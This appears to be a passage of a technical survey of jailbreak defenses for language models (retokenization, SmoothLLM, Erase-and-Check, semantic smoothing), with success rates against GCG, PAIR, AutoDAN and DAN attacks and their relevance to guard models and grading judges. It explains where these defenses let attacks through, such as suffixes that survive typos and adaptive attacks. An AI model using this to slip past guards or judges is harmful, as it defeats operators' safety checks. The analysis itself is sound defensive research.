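| SAP30 | 83% | 58% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Online templates | 40% | 32% | 53% | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| AdvBench, plain | 8% | 14% | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| HEx-PHI, plain | 17% | 23% | 33% | 2% | 3% | 15% |

Retokenization worked best against the unreadable suffixes, as expected from the fragility argument. It did little against readable attacks on Vicuna, and it made the online templates more successful. It also raised the success rate of all five readable attacks on Llama 2, which already refused most attacks without it.

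The rows for plain requests confirm the side effect from 2023 on a larger scale. Retokenization nearly quadrupled the share of AdvBench requests that Vicuna did not refuse, and paraphrasing also raised it. The other four defenses did not raise Vicuna's rate on either set, so the problem was specific to the two that alter the request's wording or tokens.

Because the refusal-phrase test is crude, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). When retokenization raised the success rate of AdvBench prompts on Vicuna from 8% to 30%, the average harm rating rose only from 1.34 to 1.58. On Llama 2, DeepInception's success rate rose from 10% to 40%, while its harm rating fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16. Many of the additional replies counted as successes must have been vague, confused or off-topic. The ratings also make retokenization look better against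 some attacks. AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna fell only from 88% to 76%, but its harm rating fell from 4.92 to 2.62, compared with 3.32 under paraphrasing.

Even by the harsher measure, retokenization can be worthwhile if enough attackers use suffixes. On Vicuna, it lowered GCG's success rate by 58 percentage points and raised that of plain AdvBench requests by 22. If all harmful requests were of one of these two kinds, retokenization would reduce the total number of successes when more than 22/80 (about 28%) of the requests had suffixes. With the 2023 figures for Vicuna, a drop of 27 points and a rise of 5, the threshold is about 16%.

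Xu and colleagues measured how paraphrasing, but not retokenization, affected performance on ordinary tasks. On MT-Bench, which scores responses to varied instructions from 1 to 10, paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 5.76 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 5.52. Retokenization increased the average time per output token by only 3% to 4%, while paraphrasing increased it by 80% on Vicuna and 115% on Llama 2.

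### What this means for a guard model

A guard model trained on normally tokenized text could have the same weakness as the chat models. Its training data includes thousands of dangerous prompts labeled unsafe, all split in the standard way, and BPE-dropout might make a new dangerous prompt different enough from those examples that the guard classifies it as safe.

The low harm ratings are not reassuring for a guard. When a chat model fails to recognize a retokenized request as harmful, the unusual tokens may also make its answer less coherent. If a guard makes the same mistake, however, the system passes the original prompt to the chat model with its normal tokens, so retokenization doesn't degrade the answer. Each miss is therefore a complete failure of the guard, and only the chat model's own refusal training can still prevent a harmful answer.

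However, some evidence suggests that a model trained solely to classify may recognize broken-up danger words better than a chat model refuses them. Li, Wu and Liu placed Llama Guard 3 in front of two chat models and sent it harmful requests with altered characters or spacing. The guard flagged about 95% of these inputs. With up to 200 attempts per request, the attack's success rate fell from 37% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 7% on Mistral-7B, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The experiment did not include BPE-dropout, though.

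The performance lost to random splits could depend a good deal on the language. In English tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 12% of its performance, but the multilingual study found an average loss of 23.8% across 27 languages. These figures are only roughly comparable because the benchmarks differed, but the multilingual study also found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. A guard that works well on retokenized English might miss much more in such a language.

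It is less clear whether outputting only a short label makes a guard perform worse under BPE-dropout. In the multilingual study, performance fell somewhat less on multiple-choice tasks than on short-answer ones, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found.

An operator could run the guard on both the normal and the retokenized prompt, and block the prompt if either copy gets an unsafe label. The guard would then still catch every dangerous prompt that it catches today, but it would have to run twice and would raise more false alarms. This doesn't work for a judge that gives grades. If the normal copy of an essay gets 8 out of 10 and the retokenized copy gets 5, the operator can't tell whether retokenization has defeated an attack or made a good essay harder for the judge to read.

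## SmoothLLM: random character changes and a majority vote

Paraphrasing and BPE-dropout give the protected model one altered copy of the input. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in October 2023, instead applies smoothing to a chat model by randomly changing characters in several copies. Its settings are the number of copies N, the percentage of characters q to change in each copy, and a voting threshold γ, normally one half.

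1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Alter q% of the characters in each copy at random, independently of the other copies.
3. Run the chat model on every copy.
4. Label each reply 1 if it contains objectionable material and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Set the vote V to 1 if the share of replies labeled 1 is greater than γ, and to 0 otherwise.
6. Return one reply, picked at random from those whose label equals V.

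If Q₁ to Q_N are the altered copies and JB(R) is the label of a reply R, then V is 1 when

(1/N) Σ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ.

With ten copies and three harmful replies, the share is 0.3, so V is 0 and the user receives one of the seven harmless replies. A tie also gives 0, so with only two copies the attack has to succeed on both.

Voting helps only if the changes break the attack more often than not, because it makes the usual result on a single copy even more likely. An attack that survives in 30% of altered copies wins a ten-copy vote only about 5% of the time. But one that survives in 70% of them wins about 85% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single altered copy would.

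### The same sentence with three kinds of change

SmoothLLM can insert new characters, swap existing ones for new ones, or overwrite a patch of consecutive characters. It draws the new characters from a set of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and whitespace characters. For example, the sentence "The landing speed is 14.2 m/s." has 30 characters, so q = 10% means three changes.

| Change | What the program does | Possible result |
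|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds a new character after each of three random positions | The laQnding sp;eed is 14.2 m/8s. |
| Swap | Replaces the characters at three random positions | The land&ng speed iK 17.2 m/s. |
| Patch | Replaces three characters in a row | The landing sp@x4 is 14.2 m/s. |

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt. The defense can't target the suffix because it can't detect whether a prompt contains an attack, according to the researchers' summary on DebugML. A grading platform has a small advantage because it can limit the changes to the student's answer.

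### Results against suffixes

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B with static attacks from GCG, the automated suffix search. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 13 phrases typical of refusals. The table shows the attack success rates with only two copies and q = 10%.

| Model | No defense | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
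| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With swaps and more than six copies, both models' rates fell below 1%.

Patches did worst, probably because they often miss the suffix. Vicuna's attacked prompts averaged 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, a patch covers 17 consecutive characters, and about 35% of its possible positions lie entirely within the harmful request, leaving the suffix untouched. Seventeen swaps scattered over the prompt make about ten changes to the suffix on average and almost never miss it.

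The best-known chart in the paper somewhat overstates the defense's performance, because it shows each model's best result from a search over five values of q and six of N. An operator facing unknown attacks can't choose settings that way. At a fixed setting of ten copies and q = 5%, SmoothLLM still cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, this time on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 harmful requests. A perplexity filter also cut it to 1% and needed no extra copies. Robey and colleagues reported success rates below one percentage point on numerous models in their 2023 workshop abstract, but claimed only "improved robustness" in the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025.

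### Results against readable attacks

PAIR has a second language model reword a harmful request until the chat model complies, so its attacks consist of ordinary language. The following success rates are for JBB-Behaviors, again with ten copies and q = 5%.

| Model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
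| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

The attack success rate fell by a little under half on Vicuna and by exactly half on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, it fell by a factor of about six here and by a factor of 29 in the chart of best settings.

The typos helped against PAIR, which is a little surprising because a reader can still follow a request with one character in twenty changed. PAIR stops once it finds a rewording that works, so many of its prompts may barely work, and almost any change could make the model refuse again. If so, the defense would be less effective against a persuasive prompt that works reliably.

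In a later test, SmoothLLM did not lower the average attack success rate, which was 13.33% without the defense and 15.17% with it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 readable attacks collected largely from public forums, code repositories and papers. They ran SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, swapping 10% of the characters in each copy, and used Llama Guard 3 to label the replies.

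The models behind that average differ widely. Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused every attack with or without SmoothLLM, and DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 4%. Granite 4.1 improved from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance. Phi-4 worsened from 24% to 38%. The same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that change, which is fairly weak evidence given that it was the largest among six models.

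Pratap and colleagues argue that typos leave the meaning of a role-play scenario intact, so the vote matches the model's usual behavior, and the added noise can do harm where that behavior is borderline. That harm would be consistent with the retokenization results, because swapping a character also splits a word into unfamiliar tokens.

All these attacks were static. Robey and colleagues found that GCG suffixes adapted to SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones, but *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports a 60% success rate on Vicuna for an adaptive version of PAIR.

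### The cost of ten copies

On a platform with 1,000 submissions, running the model on ten copies of each takes 10,000 runs, even if only 20 submissions contain an attack. If another language model labels the replies, it also has to run 10,000 times.

The delay can grow much more slowly than the number of copies. With swaps, going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt from 3.66 to 4.21 seconds on Vicuna and from 3.30 to 4.36 seconds on Llama 2, presumably because the hardware processed the copies together. An operator who pays a provider for each token would still pay for all ten copies.

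Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker needs far more queries than the defender, since GCG's default settings use about 256,000 to produce one suffix. This comparison is less reassuring for a judge, because a student can add a persuasive sentence to the end of an essay without making any queries, while the platform has to grade ten copies of every student's work.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests with 20 copies and q = 5%. In PIQA, the model chooses between two solutions to an everyday physical problem. OpenBookQA is a four-choice science test, and in ToxiGen the model judges whether a statement is toxic.

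| Test and model | No defense | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, Llama 2 | 76.7 | 64.3 | 70.3 |
| PIQA, Vicuna | 77.4 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 33.1 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| ToxiGen, Llama 2 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| ToxiGen, Vicuna | 52.9 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

In the main text, Robey and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with PIQA results for patches, which lowered Llama 2 from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna from 77.4% to 71.9%. But the attack success rates below 1% came from swaps, which lowered PIQA accuracy by 11 to 12 points. Guessing gets half of the PIQA questions right, so with swaps Llama 2 lost 12.4 of the 26.7 points it had above guessing, or nearly half.

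The SmoothLLM paper describes the defended and undefended scores as particularly close on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. But guessing gets 25% on OpenBookQA, so both models had lost nearly all their ability on it. ToxiGen is the closest of the three benchmarks to a guard model's job, but the undefended models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further. A current guard model has far more accuracy to lose, though current models may also read typos much better than these two did.

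Changing fewer characters reduced accuracy less. At q = 2% with 20 copies, PIQA accuracy under patches was 72.6% for Llama 2 and 73.2% for Vicuna. Using more copies also raised Llama 2's accuracy with 5% swaps, from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with 20. This suggests that the majority vote in these tests was on the answer itself. Under the six steps above, an honest user gets the reply to one random altered copy, and more copies wouldn't improve that reply.

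### Voting on altered copies and answering the original

Robey and colleagues tried a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote, so that the model can then answer the original prompt instead of damaged text. They set γ to (N − 1)/N, or 0.9 for ten copies, so V is 1 only if all ten replies have the label 1.

At every value of q, the variant recovered all the performance that ordinary SmoothLLM lost on a test of following precise instructions. It protected about as well as ordinary SmoothLLM. With q = 5%, PAIR succeeded 43% of the time on Vicuna (47% under the ordinary version) and 25% of the time on GPT-4 under both versions. GCG succeeded at most 2% of the time on any of the four models. The variant requires one more run of the model, on the original prompt.

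Robey and colleagues state the rule as answering the original prompt when V is 0. That would let through any suffix attack that fails on every altered copy, because V is then 0. The rule as stated could not have reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 0%.

The reverse rule fits the results better. The system would answer the original prompt only if none of the altered copies led to a refusal, and would otherwise refuse. This makes sense if the labels come from the list of refusal phrases, because any reply without such a phrase then gets a 1, even if it has nothing to do with the request. An honest request gets ten 1s, so the system answers the original prompt properly. A single refusal among the copies is enough to stop an attack.

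The reverse rule would not work with a labeler that checks for harmful content. The labeler would give 0 to every reply to a benign request and also to ten refusals of an attacked request, so the vote would be the same for both.

Requiring unanimity also makes refusals of harmless but touchy questions more likely, which the instruction test would probably not detect. If each altered copy of such a question has an independent 3% chance of leading to a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal among ten copies is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

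### The judge inside the defense

SmoothLLM can't take a majority vote on chat replies directly, because ten replies to the same question will be worded differently. Step 4 turns each reply into a label it can count, and the labeling function is itself a judge. Robey and colleagues used the refusal phrases for GCG, Llama Guard for PAIR, and GPT-4 for two other attacks.

The choice of labeler affects both the defense and its measured success. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six labelers with the majority opinion of three experts and counted false positives and false negatives separately. A false negative may lead SmoothLLM to return a harmful reply. The reported attack success rate does not reveal this mistake, because the same labeler also decides whether the final reply counts as a successful attack.

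If a labeler recognizes harm reliably, a simpler option is to run the model once on the original prompt, label the reply, and withhold it if it is harmful. This takes one run and one label, while SmoothLLM with ten copies takes ten of each. The vote is most useful with a crude labeler such as the phrase list, which only has to detect refusals, not harm.

The phrase list misclassified harmless replies when too many characters were changed. With four copies or fewer, Robey and colleagues sometimes measured a higher attack success rate at q = 20% than at lower values. The model had often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and these replies counted as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase. Robey and colleagues call the point at which a prompt loses its meaning the incoherency threshold, and recommend keeping q well below it.

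These errors can also change which reply the user gets. Suppose ten copies produce three refusals, six confused replies and one harmful answer. The phrase list gives the seven non-refusals a 1, so V is 1 and the system picks one of those seven at random. The harmful answer then has a one in seven chance of reaching the user, whereas an accurate labeler would have excluded it.

### When the protected model is a judge

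A judge already returns something that can be counted, so the extra labeler is unnecessary. Robey and colleagues took their idea from randomized smoothing, a method for classifiers, which returns the label that the classifier gives most often to randomly altered versions of an input:

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(x′) = c] is highest,

where f is the classifier and x′ is an altered version of x. A guard model's "safe" or "unsafe" fits this directly, and so does a judge's choice between two answers. The system needs N runs and no labeling calls, and it returns the winning verdict itself.

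Scores need to be combined differently. Suppose the physics answer deserves 5, the attack raises it to 9, and the alterations break the attack in seven of ten copies. The judge might give those seven copies 5, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5, and the other three 9 each. The mean is 6.2, so the attack still raises the score by more than a point. The median is 5, the score the answer deserves.

This works only if most altered copies still deserve the same grade as the original. For swaps, if c characters are essential to an answer, the share of copies in which all of them survive is roughly

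(1 − q)ᶜ.

This probability drops below one half at c = 14 when q = 5%, and at c = 7 when q = 10%. Of the 14 characters, the figure 14.2 takes up four, and the formulas for potential and kinetic energy would take up most of the rest. At q = 5%, a 200-character program in which every character is essential would survive intact in fewer than one copy in 10,000.

The damage is often easy to recognize, which helps a little. Only ten of the 100 replacement characters are digits, so a replaced digit becomes a different digit 9% of the time and usually becomes a letter or symbol. A judge may recognize "1&.2" as a corrupted number, but it still can't determine whether the original number was correct.

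Patches would leave more of the answer readable, but on long submissions they would seldom touch the attack. For a 1,200-character answer followed by a 100-character suffix, a patch at q = 5% is 65 characters long. It damages a given 13-character formula in the middle of the answer in about 6% of copies, compared with 49% for swaps, but it touches the suffix in only about 8% of copies. The attack would therefore survive in nearly every copy and win the vote. In the 2023 experiments, the suffix made up more than half of the prompt, so patches were much more likely to hit it.

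A grading platform could adapt the SmoothLLM variant that answers the original prompt. It would run the judge on the submission as written and on several copies with some characters randomly replaced, and release the original grade if the scores roughly agree. If they don't, a person would grade the answer. Either way, honest students would be graded on what they wrote. But typos may also lower the scores of good answers, so the platform would first have to measure how much the scores normally differ on honest work. The comparison would also miss any readable attack that works just as well with typos.

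The operator of a guard model also has to choose between a majority vote and a stricter rule. Erase-and-Check, an older defense that Pratap and colleagues included in their test, uses a stricter rule. It deletes more and more text from the end of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. This suits suffix attacks because one of the shortened versions will be the harmful request without the suffix.

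On the readable attacks, the filter gave all the shortened versions the same label in each of 1,800 runs, however much text was missing. It labeled them all safe in 84.28% of runs and all unsafe in the rest, so no voting rule could have improved on a single verdict. Random typos might produce more disagreement than deletions, but Pratap and colleagues did not test a guard model on copies with typos. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), a team that includes all four SmoothLLM authors, kept the vote but replaced the typos with rewordings in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*.

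## What SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee covers

Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM's vote stops a suffix attack. The formula rests on an assumption about how suffixes fail. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and still works whenever fewer change. With G for the harmful request, S for the suffix and S′ for an altered suffix of the same length,

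JB(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 exactly when d(S, S′) ≥ k,

where d counts the positions at which the two strings differ, and JB is again 1 for an objectionable reply and 0 for any other. If k = 5, four typos leave the attack fully intact and a fifth always stops it, wherever in the suffix the typos fall.

### The chance that one altered copy defeats the attack

The first step is to find α, the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. Robey and colleagues use the average lengths from their attacks on Llama 2, where the prompt has m = 168 characters, including a suffix of mₛ = 95. New characters come from an alphabet of v = 100. For swaps, the program picks M positions in the prompt, where M is q% of m, rounded down, so M is 8 when q = 5%.

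The number of picked positions that fall in the suffix, X, varies from copy to copy. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things out of n,

Pr[X = i] = C(mₛ, i) · C(m − mₛ, M − i) / C(m, M).

A swap can also change nothing, because the new character has a 1 in v chance of matching the old one. If i swaps fall in the suffix, the probability that at least k of them really change a character is

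B(i) = Σ C(i, ℓ) · ((v − 1)/v)^ℓ · (1/v)^(i − ℓ), summed over ℓ from k to i.

Multiplying the two and adding up the cases gives

α = Σ Pr[X = i] · B(i), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and mₛ.

At q = 5%, an average of 4.5 of the eight swaps fall in the suffix, and at least five do 51.3% of the time. A replacement occasionally matches the original character, which lowers this probability slightly, so α is 0.499 for k = 5.

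The SmoothLLM paper misprints the first formula, with C(M, i) in place of C(mₛ, i). At q = 5%, the probabilities from the misprinted formula add up to about 0.002 instead of 1. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) prints the correct version. For each of the three values of k that Robey and colleagues chose as illustrations, the table gives α, calculated with the correct formula, and the probability that a vote over ten copies stops the attack.

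| Characters swapped | k | α | Ten-copy vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (q = 5%) | 2 | 0.986 | above 0.9999 |
| 8 (q = 5%) | 5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| 8 (q = 5%) | 8 | 0.008 | almost 0 |
| 16 (q = 10%) | 2 | above 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| 16 (q = 10%) | 5 | 0.991 | above 0.9999 |
| 16 (q = 10%) | 8 | 0.780 | 0.99 |

At q = 5%, the result goes from near-certain protection to none as k rises from 2 to 8. An operator relying on the formula would therefore need to know k quite precisely, and Robey and colleagues did not estimate it for real suffixes. Doubling q makes the formula's result good in all three cases, but it also doubles the damage to benign text.

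Patches are much less sensitive to k than swaps. A patch usually either covers a good part of the suffix or misses it, so α stays between 0.50 and 0.61 in all six cases. At q = 5%, patches beat swaps only for k = 5 (narrowly) and k = 8 (0.50 against 0.008). At q = 10%, swaps do better for all three values of k.

The derivation also leaves out the typos' effect on the request itself. A swap that garbles the request's key word may well stop the attack, but the derivation counts only changes to the suffix.

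### Why more copies can hurt

The second step is the vote. The program alters each copy independently, so the number of copies that defeat the attack behaves like the number of heads in N flips of a coin that lands heads with probability α. SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half the copies defeat the attack, so its defense success probability is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

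| α | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the usual result, because the share of copies that defeat the attack tends to get closer to α as N grows. If α is 0.4, that share can easily reach one half by chance among ten copies, but it rarely does among a hundred. So if an attack survives most alterations, adding copies makes the defense worse, and only a different or heavier alteration can help.

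The figure of 0.37 also makes the defense look better than it is, because ties count as successful defenses. Five-to-five splits account for 0.20 of it. With eleven copies, ties are impossible and the probability drops to 0.25. A guard model can keep this advantage by treating a tie as "unsafe", but a judge that compares two answers can't, because neither verdict is a safe default.

A bigger problem for judges is that the SmoothLLM formula counts any harmless reply as a success. For a judge, α has to be the probability that an altered copy gets the *correct* verdict. Suppose the typos break an attack in 90% of copies, but the judge picks the better of two answers in only 60% of those copies. Then α is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and an eleven-copy vote gives the right verdict about 61% of the time. The SmoothLLM formula, with α = 0.9, would give a defense success probability above 99.9%.

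### Replacing the threshold with measured success rates

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether attacks really stop working at a fixed number of changes. They attacked Llama 2 and Vicuna, both in 7-billion-parameter versions, with GCG and PAIR prompts based on 500 harmful requests, and measured how often the attacks still worked after i characters had changed. There was no threshold. The success rate fell steeply at first and then leveled off above zero, following the curve

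ASR(i) ≈ a·e^(−bi) + c.

For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values are a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. These give a success rate of about 15% after two changes, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten, and the rate never falls below 1.3%.

Their explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same independent chance p of altering a critical character, the probability that the attack still works after i changes is (1 − p)ⁱ, which declines exponentially. The fitted b corresponds to a p of about 31%. The success rate of PAIR prompts generally declined more slowly and leveled off higher, as one would expect of attacks that work through their meaning.

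Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the strict assumption overly conservative, but it errs in both directions. Below k it is too pessimistic, since even one or two typos often stop an attack. From k upward it is too optimistic, because some attacks survive. Their replacement, "(k, ε)-unstable", deals with the second error by allowing an attack to survive k or more changes with probability at most ε:

Pr[JB(LLM(Q)) = 1 | d(S, S′) ≥ k] ≤ ε,

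where Q is a randomly altered prompt and S′ is its suffix. This gives a lower bound on α,

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k],

which goes into the same vote formula as before. The bound still assumes that every attack with fewer than k changes succeeds. A tighter version replaces that assumption with the fitted curve.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95% and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at 5.49 changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, the program swaps 24 characters, and at least six fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time. This makes α at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would be enough. Two copies give a defense success probability of 0.995, and ten give more than 0.9999.

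Patches fail the same requirement. Their fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2 levels off at 4.3% and falls below 5% only once 28 characters have changed, more than a 24-character patch can alter. The organization would have to accept a larger ε or damage more of the text.

The figure of more than 0.9999 is hard to believe because the condition describes a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. If every suffix survives 5% of alterations, the average survival rate is 5% and a ten-copy vote stops practically all attacks. The average is also 5% if one suffix in 20 survives every alteration and the rest survive none, but then 5% of attacks get through however many copies vote. The real distribution is probably somewhere between these two cases, and the average isn't enough to determine where.

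The curve also applies only to the model, attack and type of alteration that produced it, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra say operators would need to refit it for their own case. They assume the attacker cannot see the random changes or revise the suffix during a vote. A new kind of attack, or one that searches for suffixes that survive typos, has a different curve. The result is useful for predicting how well the defense will work against known attacks, but it does not guarantee protection against unknown ones.

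### What randomized smoothing proves for image classifiers

Randomized smoothing, from which SmoothLLM takes its vote, has a much stronger guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image and take the vote over the noisy copies. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂. Then no change to the image smaller than

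R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

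The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier or how attacks fail. If an attacker changes an image only slightly, noisy copies of the changed image look much like noisy copies of the original, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. The guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, as long as the change is smaller than R.

That reasoning does not work for a suffix attack. Swapping 5% of a prompt's characters doesn't change its length, so no altered copy of the 168-character prompt with the suffix can match an altered copy of the original 73-character request. The model's behavior on one set of copies therefore proves nothing about its behavior on the other, so Robey and colleagues had to add an assumption about the suffix.

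The classifier must still be accurate on noisy images, or the vote will reliably return the wrong class, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and both right and provably safe from changes smaller than 0.5 on 49%. Protecting against changes up to size 3 required more noise, which lowered accuracy to 44%, and only 12% of images were both classified correctly and provably safe. SmoothLLM alters the text given to a model that nobody has trained on such typos, and its formula has no term for accuracy on inputs that contain no attack.

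The number of copies also differs greatly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate p₁ with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. At that confidence level, ten copies that all agree would show only that p₁ is at least 0.501, and R would be almost zero.

### Erase-and-Check and the safety filter

Erase-and-Check, which blocks a prompt if a safety filter flags it or any shortened version of it, offers a guarantee for text that doesn't depend on the suffix being fragile. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, run the filter on the full prompt and on up to d shortened versions, each one token shorter than the last. If an attacker has appended a suffix s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, so Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt whenever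 the filter labels P harmful. On average over a set of harmful requests,

share of P + s blocked by Erase-and-Check ≥ share of P that the filter labels harmful.

The guarantee covers attackers who know the whole system, whether they write the suffix in gibberish or fluent English. The only restrictions on them are that they add at most d tokens, all at the end, and leave the request itself unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests, which may be why the defense did so poorly on the readable attacks of Pratap and colleagues.

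The filter has to recognize the original request, but it doesn't have to cope with damaged text. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on 520 harmful requests without attacks, and the same 92% is guaranteed for attacked requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, recognized all 120 test requests. These came from the same collection as the training requests, so accuracy is probably below 100% on requests from elsewhere.

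When Kumar and colleagues ran a suffix search against the DistilBERT filter alone, 20 added tokens made it label every harmful request safe. Erase-and-Check with d = 20 would have blocked all of those requests, but it needs up to 21 runs of the filter per prompt.

These guarantees don't cover safe prompts, and checking more shortened versions raises the chance of a false alarm. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version still labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Running time rises quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, because the filter must then check every combination of deletions. Even with the fast DistilBERT filter, protection against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

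A grading platform could apply the same idea by running the judge on every shortened version of an answer and recording the lowest score. If the judge always gives the same text the same score, appending a line of up to d tokens could then never raise the grade above the answer's grade without it. But the rule would also cut the last 20 tokens from every honest answer. In the physics question, a perfect answer that ends with 20.1 meters per second would lose its final value in the shortened versions, and therefore at least 2 of its 10 points.

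## Semantic smoothing: voting over several rewritings

Random typos damage ordinary text as easily as attack text. Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a language model reword each copy of the prompt, a method they call semantic smoothing. The vote works as in SmoothLLM, with ten copies. They first posted the paper in early 2024 and published the final version in December 2025.

They used seven kinds of rewriting. The right-hand column gives the likely effects of each on an answer that a judge has to grade, but they did not test these effects.

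| Rewriting | What it does | Possible effect on a graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-check | Corrects typos and grammar | Hides mistakes in a language exam |
| Verb tense | Puts all verbs in the past tense | Turns a prediction into a report |
| Synonym | Replaces verbs and nouns with similar words | Replaces "mass" with "weight" |
| Translate | Puts the prompt into French (the reply is still in English) | Makes the judge grade a translation |
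| Summarize | Shortens the prompt | Drops steps of a derivation |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt | Corrects a wrong formula |
| Format | Converts the prompt to markdown | Makes a muddled answer look organized |

The protected model does the rewriting itself, following a different instruction for each kind, so the operator doesn't need a separate paraphraser.

### Choosing a rewriting for each prompt

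Spell-checking changes much of an unreadable suffix but does little to a fluent attack, which contains few typos. Summarizing changes both, but it also changes harmless prompts more than spell-checking does. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small policy network that takes the prompt and gives each of the seven rewritings a probability, which the system uses to draw a rewriting for each copy. The network is an existing sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, with one new layer on top.

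During training, the network gains a point if the chat model refuses the rewritten version of an attacked prompt, and loses a point if it complies. On harmless prompts, it gains a point for a correct answer and loses one for a wrong answer. Each reward depends on a single rewritten copy, because running the full vote would make training much slower. The training set is small, with 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and a test of following precise instructions.

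In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues show that the network trained for Vicuna favored summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and spell-checking and changing verb tense for benign prompts. In effect, it was an attack detector that controlled how heavily each prompt was rewritten. An attack misclassified as benign would get only light changes, and PAIR still succeeded 56.7% of the time on Vicuna when all ten copies were only spell-checked.

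A grading platform would need a different reward. It would have to reward the network when the judge grades an attacked answer correctly, which would require a set of reliably graded answers to train on.

### Results against static attacks

Ji and colleagues prepared the automated attacks against undefended models, using 150 harmful requests. PromptRS refines jailbreaks by random search, and DAN is a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, followed by the AlpacaEval win rate and PIQA accuracy on harmless prompts.

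| Defense | GCG | PAIR | PromptRS | DAN | AlpacaEval | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 42.7% | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 2.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% | 19.3% | 58.7 | 25.6 |
| One paraphrase | 22.7% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 30.7% | 72.2 | 34.8 |
| Ten paraphrases | 15.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 19.3% | 76.0 | 49.6 |
| Ten summaries | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 14.0% | 63.1 | 58.4 |
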